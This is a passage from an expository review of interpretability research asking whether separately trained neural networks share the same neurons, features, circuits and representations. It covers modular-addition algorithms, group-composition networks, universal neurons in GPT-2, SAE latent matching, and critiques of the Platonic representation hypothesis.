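Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where its preference was weakest, but for only 4 of the other 13. This result is tentative because Yavuz chose the dividing line after looking at some of the data, but it is plausible because the neurons' effects roughly added up. If each of the 12 neurons lowered the preference for "Scar" by 1, any four would be enough to overturn a preference of 3.5, and the group contains three separate sets of four. Overturning a preference of 7.5 would take eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. Each neuron has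 the same effect in both cases, but only in the second does every pair of sufficient sets overlap.

When several neurons push a model's output in the same direction, more than one set of them may be enough to pass the threshold the analyst has chosen. This kind of non-uniqueness is less puzzling than two incompatible algorithms would be. The size of each neuron's effect is a fact about the network, and it may be better to report than a list of neurons that together pass the threshold.

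An intervention that changes an answer may also work partly by disrupting the original answer. When Yavuz copied activations from an unrelated two-step question, the preference for the right answer still typically fell by 85 to 92%, so the neurons did more than supply the name "Simba". But the same groups worked well on reworded versions of their own question and had little effect on other questions, even when he copied activations from the matching simpler question. They were therefore more specific than the neurons for capitals. All of these results concern 12 neurons that he selected mainly for their individual effects, in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The tests could not detect neurons outside the group that would have had the same effect.

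## Whether separately trained networks contain the same units

Mahale and Yavuz looked for circuits in existing models. Researchers can also train several networks and look for the same parts in all of them. If the networks start from different random weights, any part they share must have arisen separately in each, and it is less likely to result from the analyst's choice of threshold or dictionary size.

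A match between networks can still be misleading, because analysts usually apply the same method to every network and the method may impose its own form on the results. An SAE describes any network's activations as sums of directions, so finding such sums in ten networks does not show that all ten work that way. The networks have also usually learned from similar data, which alone could produce the match. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on networks with random weights have latents tied to particular tokens. SAEs trained on two such networks would therefore probably have many latents in common, although neither network had learned anything.

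In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits recur across models. Their evidence came from image classifiers, many of which have curve detectors in their early layers, produced by similar circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

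### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition at first looked like a counterexample to both versions. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied places numbers around circles and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 is at 30° and 3 is at 90°, so their angles add up to 120°, the position of 4. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the clock algorithm and argued that some networks use a different one, which they called the pizza algorithm.

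A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, at 60°, and doubling that angle gives 120°. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the circle. A network with only one such circle cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Its score for the right answer should therefore shrink as the two numbers get further apart around the circle, in proportion to |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.

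Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers with a modulus of 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention gave both numbers equal weight. The equal-weight network's scores depended on distance as the pizza algorithm predicts, while distance mattered much less in the network with ordinary attention. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time in the equal-weight network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs and the clock formula about 75%. They then trained networks with attention between these extremes and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock, at a point that depended on the network's width. The two algorithms covered a minority of cases, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12% of the networks with two to four layers, placed the numbers on circles.

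Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that clock and pizza networks use different algorithms. They downloaded one network of each kind and studied all the neurons with a given frequency together. If the clock network had added the angles before its MLP, the values going into these neurons would have formed a circle, with one position for each sum. They formed a disc instead, as averages of two points on a circle do, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance, as in the pizza network.

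They also recorded which pair of numbers most activated each neuron in hundreds of networks. On a statistical measure of the distance between distributions, the results for the two kinds of attention were only about 0.02 apart, while each was 0.10 to 0.12 from the results for a similar network without attention. So the clock and pizza networks are more alike than they first seemed. But Zhong and colleagues' measures did separate them, so they differ in some way, even if not in their algorithm.

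Another design, which keeps the vectors for the two numbers side by side instead of adding them, produced a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the torus and the disc as the same class of shape because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc. Grouping them this way makes universality easier to satisfy.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the shared algorithm as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so each frequency instead narrows the answer to numbers that lie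 close together on its own circle, and combining several frequencies identifies the number.

This account predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. According to one of their theorems, six randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give a 95% chance that every wrong answer scores at least 10% lower than the right one when the modulus is 59, and nine are enough when it is 5,900. The number of frequencies in their trained networks did follow a logarithmic curve.

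We should not expect separately trained networks to use the same frequencies, even if they all use the same algorithm. If a + b = c, then multiplying all three numbers by 2 and taking remainders gives another correct sum. When the modulus is prime, multiplying by a suitable number in this way can turn any frequency into any other, so the task doesn't favor any particular frequency.

### Networks that combine shuffles

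Modular addition is one case of what mathematicians call group composition. Another is finding which of the 120 possible shuffles of five objects has the same effect as doing two given shuffles one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks learn to represent each shuffle as a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and pick the shuffle whose matrix matches the product.

Mathematicians call a suitable assignment of matrices a representation, which is unrelated to the term's usual meaning in AI. The basic representations for five objects range from a single number, which records whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, to a set of 6 × 6 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two designs on seven groups, with four random starts for each, and found the same general algorithm in all of them, but the representations varied. Across 50 random starts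 on the five-object task, networks most often learned two representations, typically the single number and one with 4 × 4 matrices. Some learned more, and none learned the 6 × 6 matrices. The researchers considered this compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup for five and six objects and reported a different algorithm. Suppose five people change seats twice, and we want to know whether the person who started in seat 1 ended up in seat 5. The first shuffle moves that person to seat k, and the second moves whoever is in seat m to seat 5, so the person ends up in seat 5 exactly when k = m. A neuron can test this by subtracting a number that depends on m from the corresponding number for k, because the result is zero only when k = m. ReLU also turns negative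 results into zero, so the network needs another neuron that subtracts in the opposite order. Twenty-five tests, one for each pair of starting and final seats, identify the combined shuffle.

Chughtai and colleagues found their algorithm in every network they examined, but a second team explained networks of the same kind differently. Repeating an analysis on more networks does not rule out a mistake in the analysis.

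Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. In one network trained on shuffles of four objects, they found vectors that form the corners of a tetrahedron. The matrices move these corners just as the shuffles move the objects. Multiplying matrices and keeping track of seats are therefore partial descriptions of the same structure.

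They tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. On the five-object task, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks and ran three times as fast as checking every input. Neither earlier explanation alone gave them a useful guarantee. For the remaining networks, the weaker guarantee could mean either that the explanation is wrong for that network or that the proof allows too much room for error.

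### Neurons and features in language models

Researchers rarely know the algorithm behind a language model's behaviour, so they usually compare models by matching their parts. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) examined five GPT-2 models trained from scratch. It counted a neuron as universal if its activations on the same text correlated highly with those of neurons in the other models. Such neurons appeared early in training and became more common, especially in deeper layers. Over 80% of them remained universal later in training.

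That figure measures how long universal neurons last, not how common they are. Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced the definition, reported in 2024 that only 1 to 5% of neurons in such models were universal.

These correlations need a baseline, because the search keeps the best match among thousands of neurons, and any two neurons that respond to commas will be correlated. One could replace the second model's neurons with random mixtures of them, which contain the same information, and search again. If the mixtures match the first model's neurons as well as the original neurons did, the two models share information but not neurons.

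Matching SAE latents is harder because two models' activation spaces have different axes and perhaps different numbers of dimensions, so comparing the latents' directions directly is meaningless. Researchers must first pair latents that are active on the same text, or find a map between the spaces. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares separate dictionaries, while *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one dictionary for several models. A shared dictionary avoids the matching problem but makes it more likely that the method itself produces the agreement. Including a random network among the models would again be a good control.

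*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that features recur across random seeds only up to a rotation, which is plausible because the residual stream has no privileged axes. The paper therefore predicts that tools based on activations, such as SAEs, will transfer between networks better than tools based on weights, once researchers correct for the rotation. Its results for a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m are consistent with this.

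A rotation can sometimes align two networks' features even when the features are unrelated. In three dimensions, for example, some rotation (with a reflection if necessary) will turn any three perpendicular directions into any other three, so matching them is no evidence that the networks share features. A match is much better evidence if the features lie at various angles to each other and those angles agree across the networks, or if a rotation fitted to some features also matches the rest.

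Circuits also recur in some respects. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that Pythia models of different sizes have consistent circuits for the indirect-object task, and that Gould and colleagues found heads for successor operations, such as going from Monday to Tuesday, in several families of models. Models of different sizes have different numbers of heads, so two of them can have "the same circuit" only in that similar heads do similar jobs. Comparing individual edges would be even less useful, since repeated searches of a single model return different edges. Researchers should at least compare any overlap between two models with the overlap between two searches of one model.

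### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can also compare networks without dividing them into units, by checking whether they treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They found that image models and text models became more alike as they became more capable.

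Such findings depend on how one measures similarity. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap finds the k inputs closest to a given input in each network, then calculates the share that appears in both lists. With 1,001 inputs and k = 10, unrelated networks would share 1% of these neighbours on average. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar every pair of inputs is within each network, then scores how well the two sets of similarities agree, from 0 to 1.

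CKA can give two unrelated networks a high score. Random vectors with many coordinates are nearly perpendicular, so each network's table of similarities between inputs has large numbers where an input is compared with itself and small ones elsewhere, which makes any two such tables look alike. For n inputs and random vectors with d coordinates, the score is about d/(d + n). With 1,000 inputs, widening two unrelated networks from 1,000 to 4,000 coordinates would raise their score from 0.5 to 0.8.

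*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that both width and depth inflate the usual similarity scores. Depth can inflate them when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and keep the best match, because two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Researchers can correct for this inflation by repeatedly shuffling how inputs are matched between the two networks, recalculating the score each time, and measuring how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones.

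After this correction, the apparent convergence on global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Similarity in nearest neighbours remained, even between image models and text models, but similarity in the distances to those neighbours did not. For example, two networks might both place a beagle and a terrier nearest to a spaniel but differ in how much closer they place them than a cat. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks are converging only on shared neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast may not be simply between local and global similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears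 only when similarity is measured by nearest-neighbour overlap.

Philosophical critics object that it is unclear what networks are supposed to converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a probability distribution over events in the world is not a representation, so representations cannot become more like it in the way they become more like each other. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on how activations vary together cannot determine what a network represents, for example whether a direction stands for only dogs or for anything that is a dog or a wolf.

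### Why shared geometry does not give shared units

Even if Huh and colleagues are right, separately trained networks need not have the same units. In their mathematical version of the hypothesis, the dot product of the vectors for two events a and b equals

PMI(a, b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)))

which measures how much more often the events occur together than they would by chance. If clouds and rain each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, they co-occur five times as often as chance would predict, and their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. Two networks that had both learned this perfectly would agree on every dot product. But rotating all of a network's vectors leaves every dot product unchanged, so the networks could still have entirely different axes.

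*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that methods such as SAEs also assume that the shared structure is sparse. Even assuming sparsity may not determine a unique set of directions, because two different dictionaries can describe the same activations, as Leask and colleagues' coloured shapes illustrate. This can happen even when two networks have identical activations and therefore identical geometry on any measure.

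Networks can also have the same units and different geometry. Suppose two networks each have a separate direction for each of three colours and three shapes, but one represents colour twice as strongly as shape and the other does the reverse. The two nearest neighbours of a blue square are the other blue shapes in the first network and the other squares in the second. These lists don't overlap, although an analyst could find the same six directions in both networks.

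### Features as scientific discoveries

Some scientists train networks on data about a system and examine the networks' features, hoping to learn about the system. In 2024, the philosophers Yao and Hagar argued that such features are poor evidence about the world, because they are not unique even when networks learn the same task from similar data. They distinguish features in a network's parameters, patterns in the input that the network seems to use for its task, and real features of the system. An input pattern may not match a real feature exactly. For instance, a pattern that looks like an ear may include some of the background around the ear. Scientists have to choose among many conflicting features and interpretations, and if they are looking for something new, they lack the background knowledge to justify their choice.

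One of Yao and Hagar's examples comes from cosmology, where one analysis emphasised peaks in the data and another emphasised voids. They allow that both may contain useful information. If so, both features could be real, and the mistake would be to assume that there is only one. They recommend using such features as tools rather than as evidence, and disclosing how they were selected.

The shuffling networks learned different representations from one another, but Chughtai and colleagues could recognise what each had learned because mathematicians already had a complete list of the basic representations. A scientist who finds different features in two networks trained on galaxies has no such list to check them against.

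### Which level recurs most reliably

In small networks, algorithms recur most reliably, followed by subspaces, though researchers needed several attempts to describe the algorithms correctly. In a network trained on shuffles of five objects, Chughtai and colleagues recovered the 4 × 4 matrices almost exactly from the activations by choosing suitable axes, even though 119 neurons together computed them. Other networks that learn the same representation should have a corresponding subspace, but the random starting weights affect which representations a network learns. There is little reason to expect a particular neuron to recur.

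For large models, the evidence is strongest for shared neighbourhoods, because they survive a correction for chance and appear in models trained on different kinds of data. But they reveal the least about whether the models contain the same units. Single neurons recur only occasionally, and the evidence for shared algorithms comes from a few tasks. Barez and colleagues say that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support weak universality. They warn that if only the weak version holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not apply to another.

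The ranking partly reflects how much detail each description includes. All networks that add correctly share "a procedure for addition", but that description doesn't explain how they work. Describing a shared algorithm is more informative only if it rules something out, as the approximate remainder theorem does by predicting how many frequencies a network will learn.
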